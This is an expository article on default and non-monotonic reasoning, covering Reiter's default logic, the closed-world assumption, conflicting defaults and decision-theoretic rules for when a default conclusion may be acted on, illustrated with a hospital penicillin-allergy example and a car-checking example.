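# Default reasoning under incomplete knowledge and the cost of wrong conclusions in safety-relevant AI systems

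## Concluding by default and taking it back

Default reasoning is reasoning from what is normally true. A person or program that lacks some information assumes the usual case, proceeds on that basis, and withdraws the conclusion if contrary evidence appears, which is called retraction. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), expressed this pattern as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". He suspected that it is the rule rather than the exception in reasoning about the world, since we normally have to act on incomplete knowledge. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove earlier conclusions as well as add new ones. The subject grew out of artificial intelligence (AI) research in the 1970s. It matters for the safety of AI systems because a program that drives a car or runs commands on a server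 acts on its defaults, and it cannot always undo the action when it withdraws the belief.

Suppose a hospital's prescribing program finds no penicillin allergy in a patient's record and concludes that the patient has none. Later, another hospital writes that the patient once had a severe reaction to penicillin. The program should now drop its conclusion.

### Why deduction cannot do this

In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added, because the original proof remains valid. This property is called monotonicity, and it is what we want in mathematics.

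Classical logic suits the hospital program badly. Suppose the programmers write "every patient whose record lists no allergy has no allergy" as a strict rule. When the letter arrives, the program holds a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose they instead write the exceptions into the rule, so that it requires no listed allergy, no letter from elsewhere, no reaction that the patient forgot to mention, and so on. The program must then prove that every exception is absent before it can conclude anything, so it will hardly ever prescribe. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics* (1999), makes the same point with an example from German football. If organisers had to establish that there would be no snow in the stadium before scheduling a match, they could schedule nothing in winter. They need to be able to assume that there will be no snow, and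 to call the match off if it falls.

### The allergy example as a default rule

In Reiter (1980), in *A logic for default reasoning*, this permission became a formal rule of inference. For the hospital it reads:

NoneListed : ¬Allergic / ¬Allergic

The sign ¬ means "not". The part before the colon, NoneListed, is the prerequisite, which must be established before the rule applies. It means that the record lists no penicillin allergy. The part between the colon and the slash is the justification, which the program must be able to assume without contradicting what it already holds. In this rule, the justification is that the patient is not allergic. Despite its name, it is not evidence for anything. The part after the slash is the conclusion. The whole rule means that if the record lists no allergy, and nothing the program holds implies that the patient is allergic, the program concludes that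 the patient is not allergic. Logicians call a default "normal" when its justification and conclusion are the same, as they are here.

A default theory consists of facts and defaults. An extension is one coherent set of conclusions that they jointly allow. Reiter's definition is deliberately circular. One guesses a set of statements, applies to the facts every default whose justification is consistent with the guess, adds all deductive consequences, and checks that the result equals the guess. Antoniou gives an equivalent procedure that needs no guessing. It keeps two lists, "In" and "Out". In holds the facts, the conclusions drawn so far and everything deducible from them. Out holds the negation of each justification the procedure has relied on, none of which may ever appear in In. The procedure continues until no further default applies. If In and Out then have nothing in common, In is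 an extension.

Before the letter, the calculation is short:

- The only fact is NoneListed, so In starts with that and its consequences, and Out is empty.
- In contains the prerequisite and does not contain Allergic, so the default applies.
- In gains ¬Allergic, and Out gains Allergic. The lists do not overlap and no default remains. There is one extension, and in it the patient has no allergy.

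The letter adds the fact SevereReaction and the strict rule that a severe reaction means an allergy. Allergic follows from these by deduction, so In now contains it from the start. The default cannot apply because its justification contradicts In. There is again a single extension, but it now contains Allergic instead of ¬Allergic.

Withdrawing the conclusion did not require giving up any of the premises. The record still lists no allergy, and the default still applies to every other patient. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, stress this point with the field's standard example, a bird called Tweety. Someone who learns that Tweety is a penguin still believes that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and gives up only the belief that Tweety flies.

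Some theories need the Out list, even though it seems to have no effect here. For example, a default might let the program assume a statement and then conclude its negation. Nothing prevents the program from applying this default, but doing so contradicts the assumption it relied on. In and Out then overlap, so the theory has no extension. Theories built only from normal defaults always have at least one extension.

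### "Not recorded" and "known to be false"

The hospital's default is related to a much broader one, the closed-world assumption, which treats as false any statement that a database neither contains nor implies. In Reiter's 1978 example, a traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in the airline's schedule concludes that none exists. The assumption saves a lot of writing because negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones, and the airline does not have to list every pair of cities it does not connect. Logic programming languages such as Prolog use the same idea in their "not" operator, which succeeds when the attempt to prove a statement fails.

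The drawback is that the closed-world assumption, in Reiter's words, "presumes perfect knowledge about the domain being modeled". If nobody knows whether Air Canada flies from Vancouver to Chicago, the schedule has no entry for the flight, and the program concludes that the flight doesn't exist. A missing entry is good evidence in a timetable, which the airline controls, but weaker evidence in a hospital's records, because the hospital doesn't control what has happened to its patients elsewhere.

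A patient's record may list no allergy for three reasons: a doctor tested the patient and ruled it out, a nurse asked and the patient remembered none, or nobody asked. Under the closed-world assumption, all three yield ¬Allergic. If the record contains a negative test as an established fact, the letter reporting the allergy contradicts it, and somebody has to find out which is mistaken. If the record contains nothing about the allergy, there is no contradiction, and the system withdraws the default conclusion. A system that stores only "no allergy", without how it reached that conclusion, cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from a default that new information should replace.

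### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is information that overturns a default conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* sets out the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. The letter is a rebutting defeater because it supports the claim that the patient is allergic. An undercutting defeater only removes the support for the conclusion. Pollock's example is an object that looks red. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on it loses their reason to call it red, but gains no reason to think it is another colour, since red things also look red in red light.

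In the hospital, an undercutting defeater might be the news that last month's software migration wiped the allergy entries from a batch of records. This is no sign that the patient is allergic. It means that the empty record was never evidence of anything. The default as written above has no way to respond, because nothing in the news contradicts ¬Allergic. The programmers have to widen the justification:

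NoneListed : ¬Allergic ∧ ¬EntriesLost / ¬Allergic

The sign ∧ means "and". The program must now also be able to assume that no entries were lost. Once it learns of the migration, it cannot assume that, so the default no longer applies. The extension then contains neither Allergic nor ¬Allergic, which correctly leaves the question of an allergy open.

The closed-world assumption does not allow this repair. Antoniou writes it as a default with an empty prerequisite, "true : ¬w / ¬w" for every basic statement w, which only a derivation of w can block. A program that applies it to allergies will withdraw the conclusion that a patient has none if it derives an allergy, but will keep that conclusion if the only new information is that the allergy entries are missing.

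### Defaults that conflict

So far the letter has counted as hard fact, but its writer may have confused two patients or mistaken a side effect for an allergy. Suppose the programmers treat the letter as a second default, LetterReports : Allergic / Allergic, alongside the original rule about the record. Both prerequisites now hold. If the program applies the record default first, it adds ¬Allergic to In, and the letter default can no longer apply. If it applies the letter default first, it adds Allergic to In, and the record default can no longer apply. The theory therefore has two extensions, one in which the patient is allergic and one in which the patient is not.

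The Nixon diamond is the textbook example of conflicting defaults. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses it to distinguish two kinds of reasoner. A skeptical, or cautious, reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and so takes no view on Nixon's pacifism. A credulous, or bold, reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one extension, and so counts either view as acceptable. The credulous approach lays out all the defensible conclusions, which is useful to someone who will then choose among them on other grounds, such as what is at stake.

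Stopping at the first extension a program finds is dangerous. In the hospital example, a skeptical program draws no conclusion about the allergy, so it will not prescribe if its prescribing rule requires ¬Allergic. A bold program that tries the record default first will conclude that the patient has no allergy, even though the letter is already in its memory. In 1978 Reiter called theories whose conclusions depend on the order of derivation "clearly unacceptable". His 1980 logic keeps the conflicting outcomes, but as separate extensions that anyone can inspect.

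One way to break such a tie is to prefer the more specific rule, so that a reasoner concludes that Tweety the penguin does not fly, although birds generally do. Another is to rank the sources by reliability. Bonissone, Cyrluk and colleagues, in *Uncertainty and Incompleteness*, attach numerical strengths to the rules and select the extension with the greatest numerical support. The programmers could also add ¬LetterReports to the justification of the record default, so that the letter always overrides the record, but this approach handles only exceptions that someone anticipated. None of these methods accounts for the consequences of choosing the wrong extension, and the likelier extension is not always the safer one to act on.

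The logical literature does address the consequences of error in one place. Sometimes both sides of a conflict lead to the same further conclusion. If Nixon is a dove, he is politically active, and the same is true if he is a hawk. Each argument relies on a claim that a skeptical reasoner refuses to accept, and logicians disagree about whether the shared conclusion should stand. The encyclopedia reports John Horty's answer from 1994, which is to accept such conclusions when their value is high relative to the loss if some prove false, and to avoid them "when the cost of error rises". The right inference then depends on the stakes, which are not part of the facts or the defaults.

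### Why the field arose, and Israel's objection

AI programs used defaults before anyone had a theory of them. Reiter's survey found them in knowledge representation systems, in programming languages, and in the handling of change. Change was especially hard to handle because a deductive program needs a separate axiom for each thing that each action leaves alone. For example, it needs one axiom for the fact that painting a box does not move it, and another for the fact that switching on a light does not move it. A single default solved this by assuming that an action leaves everything as it was unless the program can deduce otherwise. By the late 1970s researchers wanted to make this kind of inference as precise as classical logic had made mathematics. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to the results. Reiter contributed default rules. John McCarthy contributed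 circumscription, which assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle added to ordinary logic an operator meaning "it is consistent to suppose that".

Within months, at a conference in August of that year, David Israel (1980) objected in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*. He praised the work as "wonderfully impressive" but argued that its motivation rested on "a confusion of proof-theoretic with epistemological issues". In his view, logic concerns what follows from what, which is a separate matter from what to believe or stop believing. His example was modus ponens, the rule that infers "q" from "p" and "if p then q". He called it "one lousy policy" to believe q whenever one believes the other two, because one may have overwhelming reasons to reject q.

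In the hospital example, the program works from the premises that the record lists no allergy and that if the record lists none, the patient has none. When the letter reports an allergy, logic can show that the premises and the letter cannot all be true, but not which of them to give up. That depends on how well hospitals keep records and how often letters are wrong. Israel wanted AI researchers to look to epistemology and the philosophy of science for guidance on such questions.

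The replies concede much of this. In his *Notes for talk May 14* (1980), McCarthy had already planned to explain why he spoke of "non-monotonic reasoning" rather than "non-monotonic logic". Nutter (1983), in *Default Reasoning Using Monotonic Logic*, agreed that settling conflicts between defaults is beyond the scope of logic, but added that non-monotonic logics would keep their appeal until someone offered another way to handle defaults. Nutter proposed an operator meaning roughly "presumably", which marks every conclusion that rests on a default. After receiving the letter, the program would hold both "presumably allergic" and "presumably not allergic", without contradiction and without retracting anything. The pair can signal a need to investigate, provided that some other part of the system can do so.

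Loui (1986), in *Real Rules of Inference*, followed Israel's advice and turned to philosophers' work on rules of acceptance, which determine when the evidence for a statement is good enough to treat it as settled. An accepted statement counts as certain in further reasoning, but the reasoner may revoke it later. This describes the program's belief about the allergy rather well. It also supports Israel's suspicion of deduction as a policy for belief. The obvious rule is to accept any statement whose probability is high enough. Loui shows the problem with this rule using a lottery, in which each ticket will very probably lose although one must win. The same problem arises in a hospital. If each of 1,000 patients with empty records has an independent 1 per cent chance of an unrecorded allergy, then "this patient has none" is 99 per cent probable for each of them, but the chance that it is true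 of all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. A program that accepts each statement can therefore validly deduce their conjunction, which is almost certainly false.

Another reply defends the word "logic". Kraus and colleagues grant Israel's observation that some of the early systems were never meant to define a consequence relation, and they take up Dov Gabbay's question of what minimum conditions a relation must satisfy to count as one. Gabbay proposed three. The first is that every premise is among its own conclusions. The second is that adding a conclusion to the premises yields no new conclusions. The third, cautious monotony, is that adding it removes none either. If the program concludes from the record both that the patient has no allergy and that penicillin is suitable, then entering "no allergy" as a fact must not remove the conclusion that penicillin is suitable. Cautious monotony preserves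 much of what deduction offers while still allowing the program to withdraw a conclusion when the letter arrives.

Reiter's logic fails this condition under the skeptical reading, which accepts only conclusions that hold in every extension. Suppose one default is "normally p" and a second concludes not-p from "p or q" if not-p is consistent. With no facts, only the first default can start, so the reasoner concludes p and therefore "p or q". If "p or q" is then added as a fact, the second default can also start. This creates a second extension containing not-p, and the skeptical reasoner no longer concludes p, even though it had already inferred the added fact. The defence therefore works better for non-monotonic reasoning in general than for its best-known system. It also leaves Israel's point about belief standing. A well-behaved consequence relation settles what to conclude from given facts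 and defaults, but somebody still has to decide which defaults deserve trust.

### A dose already given

In the logic, retraction needs no separate step, because one recomputes the extension with the new fact and ¬Allergic is absent. A working program needs some bookkeeping. Reiter imagined a travel-planning program that assumes a customer will start from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and is then told that the starting point is Los Angeles. To repair the plan without starting over, the program must have stored the defaults that supported each conclusion, so that it can delete whatever depended on Palo Alto. The prescribing program can likewise delete "no allergy", then "penicillin is suitable", then the order for the drug.

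If a nurse has already given the injection, the program can retract its belief that the dose was safe, but this does not undo the injection. The defeater therefore has to arrive while someone can still stop the act, and the logic does not represent time. A letter that would have prevented a reaction if it had arrived at nine o'clock can only explain the reaction if it arrives at ten, after the injection.

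Acting on the default or withholding action, when the default is true or false, gives four outcomes.

| | Default true: the patient has no allergy | Default false: the patient is allergic |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts and penicillin is given | The patient gets the right drug at once | The patient has a reaction, possibly fatal. This is the cost of a wrong conclusion, including what later correction cannot undo |
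| The program withholds: it checks, asks, waits or refuses | Treatment comes late, or with a poorer drug, for no benefit. This is the cost of withholding | The patient avoids the reaction, at the price of a delay or a substitute |

Both rows involve loss. Antoniou's first example of default reasoning is an emergency doctor who must guess the most likely cause of the symptoms and begin treatment, because waiting for extensive tests would be worse. For a patient with a fast-moving infection, withholding may kill as surely as the allergy would. The length of the delay also varies. Asking a conscious patient takes ten seconds, while getting records from another hospital may take a week.

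The table also allows for defaults adopted for reasons other than probability. Antoniou calls this no-risk reasoning, and his example is the presumption of innocence. Courts assume that the accused is innocent because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid, whatever share of defendants is guilty. Similarly, a hospital could have its program assume that a patient has an allergy until somebody has asked, even though most patients have none. Formally, this is still a normal default, with Allergic in place of ¬Allergic.

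Reiter's notation doesn't favour either of these defaults. The line NoneListed : ¬Allergic / ¬Allergic would be equally correct in a program that prints an information leaflet and in one that controls an infusion pump. The size of each loss and the chance of each column have to come from outside the logic, for instance through a rule that compares expected losses or one that limits how often the program may be wrong.

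## Two rules for deciding when a default may be used

Jon Doyle's *On Universal Theories of Defaults* (1988) argues on economic grounds that a reasoner should adopt a default when the expected utility of holding it exceeds that of not holding it. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng wanted a standard closer to the validity that logicians require of deductive arguments. Their *Evaluating Defaults* (2002) proposes a limit on how often a default may lead to a false conclusion. Some defaults satisfy one rule but not the other.

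### Doyle's car

Every morning Doyle packs his notebooks into his car and starts it, without first examining the engine. He simply assumes that the car works. Let b be the benefit of having the car start, c the effort of packing and starting it, C the much larger cost of checking the engine, electrical system and transmission, and p the probability that the car works. The four outcomes have these values:

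| | Car works | Car does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that it works | b − c | −c − C |
| Doubt it and check first | b − C | −C |

A driver who wrongly assumes that the car works wastes the packing and then has to check the car anyway. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

- Assuming: p(b − c) + (1 − p)(−c − C) = pb − c − (1 − p)C
- Checking: p(b − C) + (1 − p)(−C) = pb − C

Assuming is better when pC > c. The benefit b drops out because the driver gets it on the same days either way.

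If, for example, packing takes 2 units of effort and checking takes 30, the driver should assume that the car works whenever p exceeds 2/30, or about 0.07. Even a car that starts only one morning in ten meets this condition. That is a strange result if a default is supposed to describe the normal case, but it makes sense here because the driver discovers the mistake as soon as the engine fails to start and has lost only 2 units of effort.

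(Doyle's table charges no packing effort to a driver who checks the car and finds that it works, although that driver has to pack too. Including it changes the condition to pC > (1 − p)c and lowers the threshold slightly, to 0.0625.)

Doyle thinks many defaults in AI programs rest on this kind of judgment. In these cases, guessing is easier than gathering the information, errors do little damage and are easy to correct, and the missing facts may turn up later. Programmers avoid defaults when they have nothing to base a guess on, or when even a temporary error would be dangerous. Following the philosopher William James, Doyle argues that it is often better to take a position and risk error than to take none, as long as one corrects mistakes when they are discovered.

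The program seldom does the calculation. In most systems, the designer decides in advance which guesses are good and writes them in as rules. Doyle admits that designers are mostly guessing about the costs and benefits too. A rule can also remain in use after the circumstances for which it was judged worthwhile have changed, as when the driver who never checks the car in the driveway sets out over a mountain pass.

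### Adding the possibility of harm

Doyle's table leaves out the possibility that the car starts normally and then loses its brakes on the road. The extension that follows is not his. Let H be the harm when the assumption fails in use, and suppose for simplicity that every failure is of this kind. The value of wrongly assuming that the car works falls to −c − C − H, and the condition for making the assumption becomes:

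pC > c + (1 − p)H

With c = 2, C = 30 and H = 10,000, the threshold rises from about 0.07 to about 0.997. A car that is 99 per cent reliable no longer qualifies, since the left side is 29.7 and the right side is 102.

If the car works, checking costs 28 units more than assuming, which is the cost of withholding. If it does not work, assuming costs 10,002 units more than checking, which is the cost of a wrong conclusion. The system acts on a conclusion only if the conclusion's probability reaches the acceptance threshold, which is the cost of a wrong conclusion divided by the sum of the two costs. Here the threshold is 10,002/10,030, or about 0.997. Scoring rules that penalize wrong answers use the same ratio to make a system abstain when it is too unsure.

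| Harm H | Acceptance threshold | Largest tolerable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.785 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.973 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99997 | 0.003% |

Once the harm is large, making it ten times larger cuts the tolerable chance of failure to about a tenth. The threshold also depends on the cost of checking. If a check costs 3 units instead of 30, the cost of withholding falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 0.9999. If a check costs no more than packing, the driver should always check. By the same reasoning, a hospital program that can ask a conscious patient about allergies in ten seconds needs to be surer before relying on a default than one that would have to wait a week for another hospital's records.

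Thresholds this high are hard to verify. A driver who has only a record of past trips would need about 1,070 trips in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.28 per cent. For a harm of 1,000,000, the driver would need about 107,000.

The rule also requires the harm, H, to be finite. Doyle compares his car example with Pascal's wager, in which belief in God brings infinite reward if God exists and doubt brings infinite punishment, so belief is the better choice if there is any chance that God exists. Similarly, if H were infinite, the driver would always have to check the car unless failure was impossible.

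### A limit on the share of errors

Kyburg and Teng begin by objecting to how researchers write defaults. When a sensible-looking rule produces an unwelcome conclusion in some example, the researcher adjusts the rule until the conclusion goes away. This works only if the researcher already knows which conclusions are right. Kyburg and Teng wanted a test that does not depend on knowing the answer.

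Kyburg and Teng base their rule for defaults on deductive validity. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every model of its premises, where a model is a complete way things could be that makes the premises true. For a default, the conclusion must be true in almost every relevant model. They set an error tolerance δ (delta) and call a default δ-valid if, for any evidence that fits the background knowledge and to which the default applies, its conclusion is false in at most a fraction δ of the models of that evidence and knowledge.

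Suppose an audit at the hospital has established that between 98.5 and 99.5 per cent of patients with no penicillin allergy on record really have none. A new patient arrives whose record lists no allergy, and the program has no other information about her. On that information, she could be any of the patients with such a record, and the models cover these possibilities. She has an allergy in at most 1.5 per cent of them, so the default is valid at a tolerance of 2 per cent but not at 1 per cent. If a letter then reports an allergy, the default no longer applies to her, so her case does not count against it.

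A tolerance fixed in this way resembles the significance level of a statistical test. Earlier probabilistic accounts, such as those of Ernest Adams and Judea Pearl, required that making the premises probable enough could bring the probability of a conclusion as close to 1 as desired. Kyburg and Teng object that people who learn about the world from data do not have enough evidence for such high probabilities.

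They also give a recipe for deriving defaults from statistics. One compares the figures for overlapping groups, adds exceptions where the figures conflict, and deletes every rule whose lower bound falls below 1 − δ. Suppose the hospital's audit has separate figures for patients who transferred from elsewhere:

- If only 80 to 90 per cent of transfer patients with no recorded allergy have none, this conflicts with the general figure. The general rule gains the justification "not a transfer patient". A separate rule for transfer patients would be too unreliable to keep, so the program draws no conclusion about them.
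- If the hospital has seen few transfer patients and can say only that the figure lies between 50 and 100 per cent, there is no conflict, because this range contains the general one. The general rule still applies to them.

Kyburg and Teng's own example uses red birds instead of transfer patients. If two groups conflict, neither contains the other, and neither figure is more precise, each group's rule gets the other group as an exception. A program with such statistics on Quakers and Republicans would therefore conclude nothing about Nixon.

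The recipe gives programmers a reason to add an exception besides wanting the right answer. But its treatment of vague figures is worrying where errors can do serious harm. With a range of 50 to 100 per cent, half of these transfer patients could have an allergy, yet the program assumes that none do because the hospital knows so little about them. A cautious person applying Doyle's rule would use the lower figure, 0.5, and check for allergies.

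### Many small risks and the lottery paradox

A prescription usually rests on more than one default. The program may assume that the patient has no allergy, that her kidneys work normally, that she is not pregnant, and that she takes no over-the-counter medicines. Suppose there are twenty such assumptions, independent of one another, and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. The program therefore relies on at least one false assumption about 18 per cent of the time, even though every default passes the test at a tolerance of 1 per cent.

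The lottery paradox, in which every ticket will probably lose but one must win, goes back to Kyburg in 1961. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 1997) shows that it arises at any acceptance threshold short of certainty. At a threshold of 99 per cent, a fair lottery with 100 tickets is enough for the contradiction, and a higher threshold only requires more tickets.

In Reiter's default logic, a program that has concluded that 99 tickets lose cannot consistently conclude the same about the last one, so it infers that the last ticket wins. This avoids the contradiction, but any ticket can come last, so there are 100 extensions, each with a different winner. A skeptical reasoner therefore cannot conclude whether any particular ticket wins or loses.

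David Poole found the same structure in ordinary knowledge about birds. Each species is exceptional in some way. Penguins cannot fly, for example, and hummingbirds are unusually small. A program can therefore conclude by default that Tweety is not a penguin, not a hummingbird, and eventually not any kind of bird. Doerpmund points out in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* that a skeptical reasoner can then no longer conclude even that Tweety flies, because Tweety belongs to a flightless species in some extensions. Poole thought this problem was typical of any hierarchy with exceptions, because people divide a class into subclasses when each subclass is exceptional in some way.

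The error is harder to notice because the hospital's twenty assumptions do not contradict one another. Reiter's logic yields a single extension that contains them all. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of the preface, after an author who believes every sentence in their book yet expects it to contain mistakes.

Kyburg and Teng's way of controlling error across a whole extension is sequential thresholding, which comes from Teng (1997), in *Sequential Thresholds*. It applies defaults one at a time:

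1. Start with all the models that fit the facts.
2. Find a default whose conclusion is true in at least a share 1 − ε of them, where ε (epsilon) is the error allowed at each step.
3. Accept the conclusion and discard the models in which it is false.
4. Test the next default against the models that remain, and stop when no default passes.

In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and an ε of 1 per cent, the first ticket wins in one model out of 1,000, so the reasoner accepts that it loses. The second wins in one of the remaining 999, and the third in one of 998. After the reasoner has accepted that 901 tickets lose, 99 models are left. The next ticket wins in one of them, which is more than 1 per cent, so the reasoner stops without naming a winner. In Reiter's logic, by contrast, a default needs only to be consistent with the earlier conclusions, however improbable it has become.

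The size of ε limits only the risk of each step, given the earlier ones, although Kyburg and Teng write that it determines how much risk an extension tolerates. The 901 conclusions about the lottery are all true only if the winner is among the other 99 tickets, which has a probability of 9.9 per cent. The extension is consistent, but it very probably contains a false conclusion. The method does not reduce the risk from the twenty independent assumptions either. Discarding the models in which the patient has an allergy does not change the share in which her kidneys are failing, so each default is still wrong in 1 per cent of the remaining models. All twenty defaults pass, and the probability that at least one is wrong is still 18 per cent.

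In *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, Kyburg (1992) argues for a stricter test, under which an argument should persuade us only if its premises are acceptable jointly, and not merely one by one. Kyburg also proves that if each of k conclusions is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then all of them are true with a probability of at least 1 − kε. This holds whether or not the conclusions are independent, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. For the prescription, the bound on the error is 20 per cent, close to the 18 per cent that independence gives. To keep this bound to 1 per cent, the hospital would have to hold each assumption to an error rate of 0.05 per cent.

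A program that uses the joint test cannot freely combine statements it has accepted. Kyburg, in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, describes someone who will say flatly that one lottery ticket will lose, and will say the same of another. Asked whether both will lose, this person replies "I don't know" and gives the probability. Similarly, before the program acts, it has to determine which defaults the action depends on and how likely they are to be true together.

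### The argument over consequences

Doyle considers any rule based only on probability inadequate because it ignores the consequences of holding a belief. Tautologies, such as "it is raining or it is not", are certain to be true but almost always useless. He calls a rule that recommends beliefs for their probability alone a theory of "likely irrelevancies". He thinks it is equally irrational to engage in wishful thinking by adopting a belief because it is useful, regardless of its probability.

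Doyle also argues that it can be rational to assume something that is probably false. In his example, a visitor to an army base wants to ask a soldier for directions but cannot read rank insignia. Doyle advises the visitor to assume that the soldier is a colonel. Most soldiers are not colonels, but the mistake flatters the soldier, who becomes more eager to help. A rule that permits only highly probable assumptions would exclude this one.

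The example works because the visitor uses the assumption for only one purpose. If the visitor then concluded that this "colonel" could authorize entry to a restricted building, the flattering error would become a harmful one. Kyburg reserves the word "accept" for this further use, in which a statement is added to the reasoner's knowledge and serves as a premise in other arguments. A single good outcome is not enough to justify accepting a statement in this sense.

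This reflects a disagreement about what a default is. For Kyburg and Teng, a good default reflects a frequency in the world. Doyle (1985), in *Reasoned Assumptions and Pareto Optimality*, treats default rules as an agent's preferences about its own beliefs and denies that they are generalizations. He compares the rules to people planning a party, each of whom wants certain guests invited if some others are coming and others are not. A set of beliefs that satisfies all the rules it contains corresponds to a guest list that nobody could improve for one planner without making it worse for another. There may be several such lists, and on this view the preferences alone cannot determine which one to choose. Kyburg and Teng would look for statistics to settle the conflict and, if they found none that did, would draw no conclusion.

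Kyburg and Teng have their own objection to basing acceptance on decisions, aimed at the philosopher Isaac Levi rather than at Doyle. Levi would accept a hypothesis when doing so has a higher expected "epistemic utility" than suspending belief or accepting something stronger. Applying this rule requires a specific question to answer, a measure of how much information each answer contains, and a probability measure over the sentences of the language. Kyburg and Teng think this apparatus is unnecessary in some contexts and perhaps hard to justify, and they want a justification for inferences that depends less on the context.

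Part of the objection also applies to Doyle, who needs a probability, the utilities of several outcomes and a particular action, though not a measure of information. A hospital database may feed dozens of programs, including some that nobody has written yet, and its designers cannot work out the expected utility of assuming "no allergy" in each of them. But they can measure how often patients with an empty allergy record do have an allergy. That figure is worth publishing with the default, although it is not enough to determine whether the default is safe enough for an infusion pump.

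Kyburg considers it natural for the acceptance threshold to depend on what might be at stake. If the stakes never exceed ten to one, he says, a probability above 0.9 is as good as certainty. (The exact figure is 10/11, or about 0.91.) In another of his cases, the ratio of costs to benefits always lies between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the threshold is 0.75. The same arithmetic gives 0.997 in the car example, where the stakes are 10,002 to 28. So for a single conclusion with known stakes, the two rules agree as long as someone derives δ from the costs.

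They still disagree about whether one threshold can serve a whole context. In *Inference and Acceptance*, a direct reply to Kyburg, Doyle (1994) accepts that designing a nuclear power plant calls for a higher threshold than choosing a door, but he finds it implausible that every conclusion within one context needs the same threshold. Two beliefs can be equally probable even though only one is rational to accept. In the hospital, "this patient has no penicillin allergy" and "this patient still lives at the address on file" might both be 99 per cent probable. If the address is wrong, a letter is returned. A threshold strict enough for the allergy would stop the hospital from posting appointment letters, and one loose enough for the letters would let the program prescribe on weak evidence. Doyle seems right about this. The remedy is to set δ separately for each conclusion and each use, which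 turns Kyburg and Teng's limit into a form of Doyle's rule.

Kyburg came close to this. If something serious depended on whether Tweety could fly, he would rather have even a rough idea of the proportion of birds that fly than know that birds "typically" do. In his approach, one acts on the accepted conclusion when the uncertainty is small enough to neglect, and otherwise calculates expected utility from frequencies that one accepts as practically certain. How much uncertainty is negligible depends on the stakes, so someone has to consider them before acting on the conclusion without that calculation.

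Calculating expected utility still involves default reasoning. Loui's *Defeasible Decisions* describes a traveller choosing between renting an Alfa Romeo and an economy car. There is a 0.4 chance that the traveller's department will pay for the Alfa. Given its expense and the pleasure of driving it, the Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, for an expected value of 3.4. The economy car is worth 2, so the traveller should rent the Alfa. Then the traveller remembers that the head of department will be annoyed. This lowers the Alfa's two values to 8 and −4 and its expected value to 0.8, so the traveller should rent the economy car instead.

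Loui treats each such calculation as an argument that a fuller one can defeat. Adding H to the car example defeated the earlier calculation in this way. At p = 0.9, the driver should assume that the car works if nobody has thought of brake failure, but should check it if somebody has. Doyle's rule can weigh only the harms that the designer has listed.

### Defaults as permission to ignore something

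In *On Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Defaults*, Brafman and Friedman (1995) argue that the purpose of defaults is to let a decision maker quickly reach decisions close to the best possible by ignoring some possible states of the world. They consider a default acceptable if the states it ignores have little impact on the decision, measured by combining probability and utility.

Suppose the car's radio has a 30 per cent chance of being broken and its brakes have a 0.5 per cent chance of being faulty. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, Kyburg and Teng's rule allows the assumption that the brakes work but forbids the assumption that the radio works. This is the wrong way round for deciding whether to check the car before driving to work. The state of the radio doesn't affect that decision, but assuming that the brakes work leads the driver to skip the check. In the earlier example, with a harm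 of 10,000, skipping it makes the expected result about 22 units worse.

On this view, whether a default is acceptable depends on the choice being made. A doctor choosing between two drugs unrelated to penicillin can ignore a possible penicillin allergy, even if the patient quite likely has one. If both drugs are unavailable and penicillin becomes an option, the doctor has to consider the allergy. The default has become unacceptable because the available actions have changed, even though the doctor has learned nothing new about the patient. A system that checks only for new facts about its patients would miss this.

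Brafman and Friedman show that conclusions chosen for convenience must still satisfy the conditions of cumulative reasoning. These include cautious monotony, which Reiter's logic violates under the skeptical reading.

Poole had applied decision theory to defaults three years earlier in *Decision-Theoretic Defaults* (1992). Brafman and Friedman compare his approach with theirs and show how to combine the two in a framework for reasoning about decisions.

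Judging defaults by their impact is awkwardly circular. To know that a possibility has little effect on a decision, somebody has to evaluate it, which is the work the default was supposed to save. A designer can do this work once for a decision that a system will face thousands of times, but not for a decision that nobody foresaw.

### Deciding without numbers

All these proposals use probabilities, and most also use utilities. Neufeld and Poole point out in *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* that researchers introduced defaults partly to avoid needing such numbers. Boutilier (1994) explains in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* that these numbers are hard to get because calibrating a user's preferences completely takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of worlds, so twenty facts give more than a million.

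Boutilier instead ranks possible worlds in two ways, by how normal they are and by how much the user would like them. The basic preference statement, I(B | A), is read "ideally B, given A" and means that B is true in the most preferred of the worlds where A is true. Like default beliefs, preferences can have exceptions. A user may prefer coffee, but prefer tea if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while, and prefer coffee after all if it is late at night. These three statements are consistent in the logic, and they obey the same formal laws as statements about what is normally true. Because users seldom list all their preferences, the system assumes by default that they have none beyond those they have stated.

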